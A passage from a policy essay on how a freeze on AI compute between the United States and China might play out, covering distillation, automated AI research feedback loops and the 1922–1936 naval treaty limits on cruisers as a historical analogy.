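According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress has tried to explain the seven-month gap by estimating how large it should be. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the Institute reasons that the top American laboratories' 16 to 1 advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, partly from experiments in distilling DeepSeek-R1, that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the observed gap.

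With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, as in the table above, a 16-fold gap takes 12.6 months to close. 80,000 Hours describes the same estimate of distillation as equivalent to four times as many chips, and a fourfold gap takes 6.3 months to close at that rate.

But the result depends heavily on the estimate of distillation. If distillation were worth only twice as many chips, it would win back about three months, and if it were worth ten times as many, it would win back more than ten months. The evidence, which Ho calls shoddy, allows for a wide range. His review for Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into smaller models cut compute severalfold on a test of science questions and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other techniques,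 so Ho treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit for that case.

The Institute's sum also leaves no room for other benefits of following. Chinese laboratories buy training data later and more cheaply, hear about American methods and sometimes steal things, so ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months. If so, either Chinese laboratories lose time in some other way or the American lead is longer than seven months. Both are plausible, given the models that American companies hold back.

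Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The article also suggests that distillation may matter more than it used to because American firms now spend over half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers avoids using much of that compute.

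A rough test of these estimates began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies made distillation harder and Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap may grow to nine months, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Nine months would be over a third of the way from 6.5 to 13 months. Because the two changes came at about the same time, even a clear widening wouldn't show how much each one contributed.

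Under a stock freeze, the same advantage would be worth more time. When neither side can add chips, closing a fourfold gap in effective compute takes 15 months of progress at g = 3. If the smaller side lost access to its rival's models after signing, it would lose those 15 months. Its negotiators would therefore have reason to care about access to foreign models almost as much as about chips.

Estimates of how long a lead could last under the most favourable conditions are about two years at most. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that expecting an American lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic, even with extremely aggressive export controls (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter rules, thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington stops distillation and closes the loopholes in its chip controls. Both estimates include the effect of having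 more chips, so a lead from better methods alone would be shorter.

### Whether the side with fewer chips could innovate faster

So far the larger side has led in methods. The smaller side could narrow the effective compute ratio if it were better at inventing them, and some people think a shortage of chips has this effect.

Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. It considers three ways they might do so: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, although copying could bring them close enough to try for the lead. None of these approaches helps if the leaders gain just as much.

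Ho thinks copying goes in both directions, and that large laboratories may be quicker at it. He has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1, while DeepSeek took months. This is hearsay, and it doesn't count the time needed to release a product. He also cites a study of firms in other industries, in which a 10% rise in research spending by a firm's technological neighbours raised the firm's own market value by 2 to 3%. An effect of that size wouldn't make up for a tenfold difference.

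Scarcity may produce better inventors. A laboratory with few chips has to save compute, and it can risk trying an odd design because its training runs are small. A laboratory planning an enormous run loses far more if such a design fails, so it may stick to designs it trusts. DeepSeek is the best example. Allen found that all its innovations were improvements in algorithms and architecture, and that some were new while American laboratories had discovered others independently. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on efficiency.

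Ho replies that richer laboratories can run more experiments and hire better researchers, and that they have a better track record. Language models built on Transformers, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Barnett's finding that many innovations needed little compute weakens the point about experiments, but the track record still suggests that something about rich laboratories helps, perhaps their staff.

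People in China's AI industry doubt that scarcity has made their laboratories bold. One Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* said they were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking hard. The newsletter AI Under Heaven blames pressure to release products quickly, and a former ByteDance researcher told it that some laboratories distilled Claude just to be fast. If they're right, scarcity pushes laboratories towards imitation at least as strongly as towards invention.

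A treaty would also make compute scarce for American laboratories. At present they can buy more chips, while Chinese laboratories have to economise. Under a freeze nobody could buy more, so American researchers would have the same reason as Chinese ones to look for savings, and more compute to use in the search.

The r × g^L formula can allow for both sides inventing things. Suppose the larger side contributes a share p of all algorithmic progress and each side takes L years to adopt the other's ideas. The larger side's advantage per chip is then

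g^((2p − 1) × L)

If each side contributes half the ideas, the exponent is zero and neither side leads, however slowly ideas travel. Extrapolating Parrack's estimates to a 9 to 1 balance gave the larger side about three times the research speed, so its share of new ideas, p, is three-quarters. At g = 3 and a lag of seven months, its advantage per chip is 1.4, compared with 1.9 if it produced all the ideas. The effective compute ratio becomes 12 to 1. If Americans could use Chinese ideas immediately, because Chinese laboratories publish them, the advantage would be 1.6. If the smaller side somehow supplied three-quarters of the ideas, it would need to keep each one private for four years to draw level.

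A steady stream of small inventions is therefore very unlikely to overturn a 9 to 1 freeze, but a single large invention might do so for a while. If the smaller side found a method that made its chips nine times as productive and kept it private for seven months, it would match its rival's effective compute during that time. Ho thinks software innovations of that size are rare and names reasoning models as one possible exception, but those came from OpenAI, which had far more compute than any Chinese laboratory.

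## Whether automated research makes a small lead compound

In the r × g^L model, a lead of a fixed number of months never compounds, because being ahead doesn't help the leader find the next idea sooner. That could change if AI systems did the research. A better algorithm would let its owner run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and they might then find the next algorithm before the rival's could. The argument that a small lead would grow in this way under a cap needs four premises:

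1. AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.
2. Better algorithms make this AI workforce larger or more capable without any new chips.
3. The extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress speeds up.
4. The rival can't copy the results as fast as the leader produces them.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one by automating AI research, and that rivals who expected this might strike first. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

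### How much of the research AI does now

AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post that it had used its own models to make those ratings.

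Neither share measures how much faster the research goes. People still choose most of the projects and wait for experiments to finish, so a laboratory could automate nearly all its coding and speed up only a little. The available estimates of speed are mostly staff's own reports. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic staff who reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, and a survey by the research organisation METR in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

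Spending on AI agents has risen quickly too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend about $150,000 over a working year, though this figure measures what OpenAI spends on agents, not how much research they produce.

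In one test, researchers at METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low-hanging fruit. If that holds more generally, a state with nine times as many automated researchers would mainly exhaust the easy improvements sooner.

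### A loop that accelerates and a loop that fades

Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, ρ. If doubling all the research effort ever spent doubles algorithmic efficiency, ρ is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, ρ is 2. Once AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency roughly doubles the number of AI researchers. At a ρ of 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Each doubling is quicker than the last if ρ is above 1 and slower if ρ is below 1.

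Chan and colleagues write this as

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β), with ρ = λ/β

where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. They use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes ρ about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The table compares this with a loop that stays steady and one that fades (λ = 0.7 and β = 1). The last two columns follow two states with equal chips, one of which starts with algorithms twice as efficient, and assume that neither copies the other.

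| Returns to research (ρ) | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Leader's advantage after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | 3-fold | 14-fold |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold |

The follower stays 4.5 months behind in every row because it goes through the same steps as the leader at the same speed. The leader's advantage grows in the top row only because progress per month increases. In the bottom row, the advantage shrinks even though nobody copies anything.

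With a ρ of 1.4, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. About two months later, the formula gives infinite efficiency, so it can describe only part of any real acceleration.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Ho and Whitfill estimated ρ for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so only the last excludes values below 1, at which the feedback from automated research would fade. The data also come from years when compute was growing. Chan and colleagues accept that some gains credited to research may have needed the extra chips, and that ρ would be lower with compute fixed.

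Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the older estimates of ρ err in both directions. They are based on efficiency tripling each year, and using his preferred figure of tenfold would raise ρ. They also leave out the progress that came from training larger models, and accounting for it would lower ρ. On balance, he thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he used to, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15%.

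Cunningham and colleagues take a different route. They ask how much research productivity has to rise with each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. Their condition is

ρ × (proportional rise in research effort per point) × (points gained from a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency) > 1

They set ρ to 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have tripled each year, and the last term to 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each point then has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Even if AI has since made researchers four times as productive, the gain is only about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to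 be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on g. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop passes it. The loop falls short again if the true gain in productivity is only twofold, or about 4% per point. If efficiency instead grows 1.5-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs, the threshold rises to about 42%. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

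### Chips as researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a laboratory could run if AI matched human experts while using as much compute as today's models. OpenAI has enough compute to produce about 10^13 tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. A rival with a ninth of the compute could run about 2 million. Leading companies now employ only thousands of human researchers, so both sides would have a far larger workforce than any company has today, and the balance would depend on how much the larger side's additional millions could contribute.

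The additional automated researchers would contribute much less than their number suggests. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. This implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a 9 to 1 advantage is worth a factor of about three. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a scenario in which America stays ahead, estimates that a thousand times as much research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold. At that rate, nine times as many researchers would be worth a factor of 2.8. The estimates agree well, but both are judgments rather than measurements, and AI Futures Project holds the compute for experiments fixed while Parrack lets it grow too.

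Even a modest difference in speed can matter once research accelerates. Suppose two laboratories start with the same algorithms, neither copies the other, and one works 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the faster one's algorithms are 2.4 times as efficient as the other's when ρ is 1, and 4.6 times as efficient when ρ is 1.4.

A difference in speed also makes the usual measure of a lead misleading. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In the example, the calendar lag after a year is just under six months, but the slower laboratory would need nearly eleven months to reach its rival's present position. A government that looked only at the lag would therefore underestimate how long it could safely pause.

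### What happens when g rises and the lag stays the same

If AI speeds up research everywhere but a rival still takes seven months to adopt each advance, the same lead gives a larger advantage. The table applies the r × g^L formula to stocks frozen at 9 to 1. The last column gives the lag that would keep the leader's advantage per chip at its level when g was 3.

| g | Advantage per chip from a seven-month lead | Ratio of effective compute | Lag that keeps the advantage at 1.9 |
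|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 17 to 1 | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.8 | 34 to 1 | 3.3 months |
| 100 | 15 | 130 to 1 | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 | 56 | 510 to 1 | 5 weeks |

A g of 1,000 is less implausible than it sounds, because it requires doublings less than four times as frequent as those Chan and colleagues start from. At that rate, the leader would have a 56-fold advantage even with equal compute stocks or a common per-run ceiling. The balance would hold steady only if copying sped up in step with research.

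*Agreements Have a Clock* instead assumes that copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so the lead grows only if research widens it faster than copying closes it. In the loop with a ρ of 1.4, a small lead between states with equal chips would initially widen by about 5% a month without copying, so copying that closed 10% of the gap each month would shrink it at first. But the widening rate rises as research accelerates and reaches 10% after nine months, and from then on the lead grows despite the copying.

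Sytsma (2026) finds a similar division in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report that models two competing economies. In some of its thousands of simulations, copying and other balancing forces erode the lead, while in others a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The follower does much better if it acts while the gap is small, and its efforts mostly fail once a research loop of this kind is established. This worsens the commitment problem, because a state that expected to be the follower would have a strong reason to act early.

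### What could slow the loop

If experiments need compute that extra researchers can't replace, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu show that when chips and researchers are complements, automated research can keep accelerating only if each idea makes the next so much easier to find that a fixed team of humans would accelerate too. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors fall well short of that. But Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether chips and researchers are complements. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that a freeze would slow progress sharply, which can't settle the question either, because they assume that labour isn't the constraint.

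Some work also takes time regardless of how many researchers do it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that there is probably a minimum time between one generation of AI and the next, which would limit how fast efficiency could grow. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation took three months and doubled efficiency, g could not exceed 16, and a seven-month lead would give at most a fivefold advantage in efficiency. Developers might avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

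Scale-dependent gains would slow the loop as well, because a freeze stops training runs from growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

where T is the compute of the training run. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, effective compute climbs to 100 and then stops, however many AI researchers are at work. Under a common per-run ceiling, both sides would end up at the same limit, even if one got there first. But under a stock freeze with largest runs of 9 and 1, they would end up at 81 and 1, so automated research would widen the gap and then stop.

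Real algorithms aren't this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many algorithms that need scale because their compute was growing. With compute frozen, AI researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, and the loop might continue.

### Whether copying would speed up too

A follower could use its own AI researchers to reproduce the leader's methods, so copying might well get faster. The leader could respond by sealing off its laboratories. AI Futures Project doubts that it could seal them completely, because many human researchers would quit if their government moved them to a secure military base and took away their phones.

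Secrecy also weakens the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI progress rather like an epidemic, in which each improvement leads to more improvements in the same laboratory and in others. Suppose each unit of progress at one of two laboratories leads to 0.8 more units there and 0.3 at the other. Each unit then leads to 1.1 more in total, and progress accelerates. If the laboratories stop sharing, each is left with 0.8 and the loop fades. Secrecy could then protect a laboratory's lead but stop it from compounding. But if each unit of progress at the leader leads to more than one further unit there, the leader can accelerate alone. The paper's closed scenario is close to this, with the leading laboratory exactly at the threshold of 1 and the other two below it.

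### What a cap does to the AI workforce

A stock freeze limits how many AI researchers each side can run, though better algorithms would still raise the number per chip. It also stops a slower feedback loop, in which AI earns money that its owners spend on more chips. Sytsma finds that reinvestment can make a lead permanent even without automated research. Under the freeze, companies could still spend their revenue on better training data.

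Under a ceiling on the size of each training run, the side with more chips could run more AI researchers and keep buying chips to run still more, so its research would stay faster even though its training runs were no larger than its rival's.

Negotiators could instead cap the compute each side spends on research, as Parrack proposes for American laboratories. If both sides had the same limit, the side with more compute would lose its threefold advantage in research speed but keep its advantage in deployed AI. The side with better algorithms would still get more research out of its allowance, so a lead in algorithms could still compound.

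## Treaty cruisers and naval competition in quality under the Washington limits

No government has frozen its AI compute, so the closest evidence on what rivals do when they can compete only in quality comes from arms control. In Washington in February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped their warships by weight for almost fifteen years. Designers remained free to get as much as they could out of each ton.

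### What the five navies agreed to

The treaty capped different ships in different ways. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), gave each navy a total tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no navy could start building a new one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate totals of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan.

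Every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of these ships as it liked. The rule mattered most for cruisers, the fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping.

The treaty worked like a stock freeze for battleships, holding the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5 to 3. Its cruiser rules were more like a per-run ceiling, since they set the same limit on every ship but did not limit the total.

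The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's displacement. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the obvious method was to weigh each ship with some fraction of its fuel and water on board, but that the Americans objected. The final definition, "standard displacement", counted the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve boiler water. This suited the American navy, which might need the fuel to cross the Pacific. *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built under the treaty, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and weighed about 11,500 fully loaded.

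The treaty had no inspectors. Each government simply told the others the displacement, dimensions and building dates of its new battleships and carriers.

### How the ceiling became the standard design

The 10,000-ton limit was based on ships that already existed or were being designed. Britain had just built the *Hawkins* class, at just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and did not want a rival to build much bigger cruisers. American planners had spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns.

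Once the treaty allowed cruisers with 8-inch guns, the major navies felt they had to have them, because such a ship could outrange and outfight anything smaller. The type became known as the treaty cruiser, and there were about seventy in the world by 1931, by a rough count in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931). *Treaty Cruisers*, written by an American critic, argues that the type was a mistake. Navies wanted it, the article says, because it was the biggest cruiser allowed and because others had it, although the fighting of 1914–18 had given European navies no reason to build one. The article also says the treaty's framers did not foresee that their limit would raise spending by forcing a new type of ship on everyone.

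Designers now had to divide a fixed weight between guns, speed, armour and range. Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-190* reproduces an American sketch from November 1923 that favoured guns and speed over almost everything else. Even with no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the design was too heavy and too expensive. The table compares it with three classes that navies did build.

| Design | Standard displacement | Main guns | Speed | Side armour |
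|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sketch, 1923 | meant to be 10,000 tons | twelve 8-inch | 34 knots | none |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 9,100 tons | ten 8-inch | 32.5 knots | 2.5 to 4 inches |
| *Kent* (Britain) | about 10,000 tons | eight 8-inch | 31.5 knots | very little |
| *Myōkō* (Japan) | about 11,000 tons | ten 7.9-inch | about 35 knots | 4 inches |

The British gave up armour for long range and good handling in heavy seas, since their cruisers had to patrol an empire. The Americans chose more guns, but their armour could not keep out an 8-inch shell. They also saved more weight than they needed to, so *Pensacola* was 900 tons under the limit, and the ship rolled badly because it was top-heavy.

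Later American cruisers carried nine guns in three turrets instead of ten in four, which freed weight for protection. Shipbuilders in several countries replaced riveted joints with welded ones, which needed less steel, and used aluminium for fittings. Japanese designers made the side armour part of the hull's structure, so the same steel both protected the ship and strengthened the hull.

Even with these economies, the 8-inch cruiser may not have been the best use of 10,000 tons. The U.S. Naval Institute's critic pointed out that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, so a 6-inch cruiser that got close enough could overwhelm a treaty cruiser. In the mid-1930s Britain, France and Italy stopped building heavy cruisers, and Britain turned to ships with twelve 6-inch guns. For roughly a decade, navies had all built cruisers up to the treaty limit, even though that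 limit didn't mark the best design.

### Ships over the limit

British, French and American designers mostly kept to the 10,000-ton limit. Japan's *Myōkō* class exceeded it because the naval staff kept asking for more weapons during construction, and Japan later had to rebuild the ships to reduce their weight. Italy's *Trento* class sacrificed protection for speed. The *Zara* class that followed was much better balanced, but all of Italy's heavy cruisers exceeded the limit.

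Germany hadn't signed the Washington treaty, but a 1935 naval agreement with Britain was supposed to hold its cruisers to the same 10,000-ton limit. Its *Admiral Hipper* class displaced over 14,000 tons.

Some of these ships looked better than their rivals largely because of the extra weight. *Myōkō* had nearly the same guns as *Pensacola*, somewhat thicker armour and about 2.5 knots more speed, but it also weighed about 1,900 tons more. Its designers were skilled, but they were also working to a looser cap.

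### The London treaty and the *Mogami* class

Britain and the United States tried to stop the cruiser race at Geneva in 1927. The talks failed because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The 1931 critic attributed the difference to fuelling bases. Britain had them along the world's trade routes, so a 6,500-ton cruiser suited it well, while the United States had few and needed at least 9,000 tons to carry enough fuel. Equal cruiser tonnage would therefore not have made the two navies equally strong.

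They compromised in London in 1930, partly because the Depression had left every government short of money. According to Naval Gazing (2019), they extended the pause in battleship building by five years and limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The treaty now also limited total cruiser tonnage, in two classes divided by gun size.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
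|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 tons | 146,800 tons | 108,400 tons |
| Light cruisers (guns up to 6.1 inches) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

Japan's navy was unhappy that its heavy cruiser allowance was 60% of the American one, because it planned to use heavy cruisers in the main line of battle. It responded with the *Mogami* class, which Japan declared as light cruisers within the 10,000-ton limit. The ships displaced over 12,000 tons and carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed on a light cruiser. The designers planned from the start for the navy to replace the turrets with ones carrying ten 8-inch guns in total. The navy did so in 1939 and 1940, when no treaty forbade it.

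The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which also put fifteen light guns on a heavy cruiser's hull, though the Americans never replaced them with larger ones.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes the system's short life to Japan's unhappiness with its second-class status. Ship design had little to do with the decision. Japanese negotiators had objected to the 5 to 3 ratio from the beginning, and accepted it partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This is a clear precedent for Goldstein and Salib's prediction that China would reject permanent second place in AI.

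Britain, the United States and France signed a replacement treaty in 1936. It did not cap total tonnage, but it limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. It also limited battleships to 14-inch guns unless one of the original treaty powers did not sign. Japan did not sign, and in 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and was nearly twice the size the old treaty had allowed.

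### Three ways around a limit on tons

People who cite this history against compute caps often run together three different things that navies did.

Naval designers used welding, triple turrets and armour that doubled as structure to fit more fighting power into each ton the treaty allowed. Algorithmic progress is similar in that it gets more capability from the same amount of compute.

Navies also moved into classes that the treaty didn't cap, or capped less tightly, and after 1922 the race in battleships became a race in cruisers. The 1922 treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside the carrier total. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) closed that gap by counting carriers of any size. Japan had already begun the ship and, since keeping it small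 no longer exempted it, added a second hangar that made it top-heavy.

The Washington limits never covered land-based aircraft. Tsukamoto, in *Naval Air Operation*, describes how Japan developed bombers with a combat radius of 650 miles to attack American ships from its Pacific islands. In December 1941 such bombers sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to take compute that it can't use in a capped training run and use it to run its models, or put it into clusters too small to count toward the cap.

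The third thing was cheating, as with the overweight cruisers. Its counterpart in AI is a hidden stock of chips.

Overweight ships, better designs and uncapped classes need different remedies. Inspectors who weighed every ship would have caught the *Zara* class but could have done nothing about triple turrets. Drafters can deal with uncapped classes by writing better definitions, though they usually find the gap after someone has used it. By 1936 they had learned to define an exempt ship by several features at once. Under the treaty text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a warship of up to 2,000 tons counted as minor only if it had no gun above 6.1 inches, no torpedoes and a speed of no more than 20 knots.

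Japan caught up with the United States in heavy cruisers mainly by building ships in one class that it could convert to another once the treaty ended. It cheated somewhat on weight to make this possible, and better design per ton contributed very little. The London treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, but when the two countries went to war in December 1941, each had 18. Japan had added four ships of the *Mogami* class and two of the *Tone* class, and all six had been planned as light cruisers.

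### How quickly designs spread

All five navies adopted the general idea of a treaty cruiser almost at once, because the treaty specified the largest legal ship. Matching particular designs took longer. *Mogami* entered service in 1935 and *Brooklyn* in 1937, so the Americans were about two years behind in putting fifteen light guns on a large hull. They needed only to know that Japan was doing it, not to see the blueprints. DeepSeek took four months to respond to o1, working from a similarly small hint.

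Japan gained a lasting lead from a weapon its cruisers carried, though no navy gained one from the shape of its cruisers. In the mid-1930s Japan began to fit its ships with torpedoes that ran on pure oxygen and went much farther than foreign ones. It kept them secret, and American officers did not understand their range until 1943, after losing several ships to them. An outsider can photograph a ship and count its turrets but can't see a torpedo's range. An algorithm is similarly hard to observe if its owner keeps both the method and the results private.

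Navies could share advances quickly when they wanted to. Britain sent the plans of its first purpose-built carrier to the United States in 1917, when they were allies. Between the wars, according to Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011), the two navies competed and hid their advances from each other. Britain invited American observers onto its carriers again in the winter of 1940–41, and they reported on its use of radar to direct fighters. An American admiral had tested the method in exercises by August 1941. Advances took under a year to pass between the navies when they were friendly but could take many years when they were rivals, and no change in the tonnage caps explains the difference.

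### How Britain lost its lead in carriers

Britain finished the First World War far ahead in naval aviation. By the time of the Washington treaty it had commissioned five carriers and was building two more. The United States had not yet commissioned its first, and Japan was still building one. By 1939 Britain's carriers and aircraft were mostly obsolete, and the United States and Japan had the best carrier forces in the world.

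The tonnage cap may have contributed. Tsukamoto argues that Britain had to keep using its old ships because the treaty kept it from building large new carriers and experimenting with them. The United States and Japan had no large carriers, but the treaty let each navy convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. This incentive to convert was perhaps unintended, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty. The Americans converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

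But the treaty also classed every carrier built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, and let its owner replace it at any time within the total. Britain could legally have scrapped its early carriers and built better ones. van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, thinks a lack of money prevented this, and that the Royal Navy kept learning the wrong lessons from its early carriers. He also doubts that the Americans would have built more carriers without a treaty. They would have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers, and a battleship race with Britain might have used up the money for aircraft. On this evidence, the cap helped the latecomers more by giving them spare hulls than by holding Britain back.

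Who controlled the aircraft mattered at least as much. In 1918 Britain put all its military aircraft under a new Royal Air Force, which wanted bombers. The air force took over the navy's pilots, designed the navy's aircraft and, according to van Tol, consistently opposed larger air groups on carriers. The American navy kept its own aviators and gave them a bureau and a path to promotion. Officers at its war college also simulated carrier battles in games.

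One of those officers, Joseph Reeves, concluded from the games that a carrier's striking power depended mainly on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once. In 1925 he took command of the small experimental carrier *Langley* and drilled its crew to launch and land aircraft faster and to park them on deck instead of taking each one below. Within a few years the number of aircraft it operated rose from about 14 to around 40, though the ship was no larger. British crews kept stowing their aircraft in the hangar, so their carriers operated fewer for their size until well into the Second World War.

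This is the closest thing to a new algorithm that emerged under the naval caps. It roughly tripled what a fixed tonnage could do and needed almost no extra steel, but a rival took years to adopt it. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that the three navies had similar technical opportunities but differed in their institutions' capacity to use them, which fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. Britain's early lead didn't help, because its experienced people now worked for an organisation with other priorities. A government that froze its compute and gave the chips to an agency uninterested in the research could lose a lead in the same way.

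### How far ships resemble chips

Tonnage is a reasonable stand-in for compute, since governments can count both, and ship design is a fair stand-in for algorithms. Naval negotiators argued about whether fuel counted toward tonnage, as AI negotiators would argue about how to count rented chips and convert different chips into H100-equivalents. The naval negotiators also found that the same tonnage was worth more to one side than the other.

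The comparison with AI fails on the speed of improvement, which was much slower for cruisers. A crude index of a cruiser's gun power is the number of guns multiplied by the cube of their calibre, since a shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its width. On this index, *Kent* had 1.4 times the gun power of *Hawkins*, a 1915 design, and *Pensacola* had 1.7 times. Both were about the same size as *Hawkins* and came about ten years later, so the gain was around 4 or 5% a year. The index ignores speed, armour and accuracy, but it would have to be wrong by a huge margin for cruisers to have improved nearly as fast as AI. Even a forecast in which a freeze sharply slows AI research has efficiency rising 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 1.3-fold at 5% a year.

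The table shows how this changes the arithmetic of a cap. The second row uses the 5 to 3 ratio between the American and Japanese battle fleets, and the third uses the 20% by which the *Mogami* class exceeded its limit.

| | Warships, 5% a year | AI, g = 2 | AI, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement per capped unit in eight years | 1.5-fold | 256-fold | 6,561-fold |
| Private lead in design that would cancel a 5 to 3 disadvantage | 10 years | 9 months | 6 months |
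| Design progress equal to exceeding the limit by 20% | 4 years | 3 months | 2 months |

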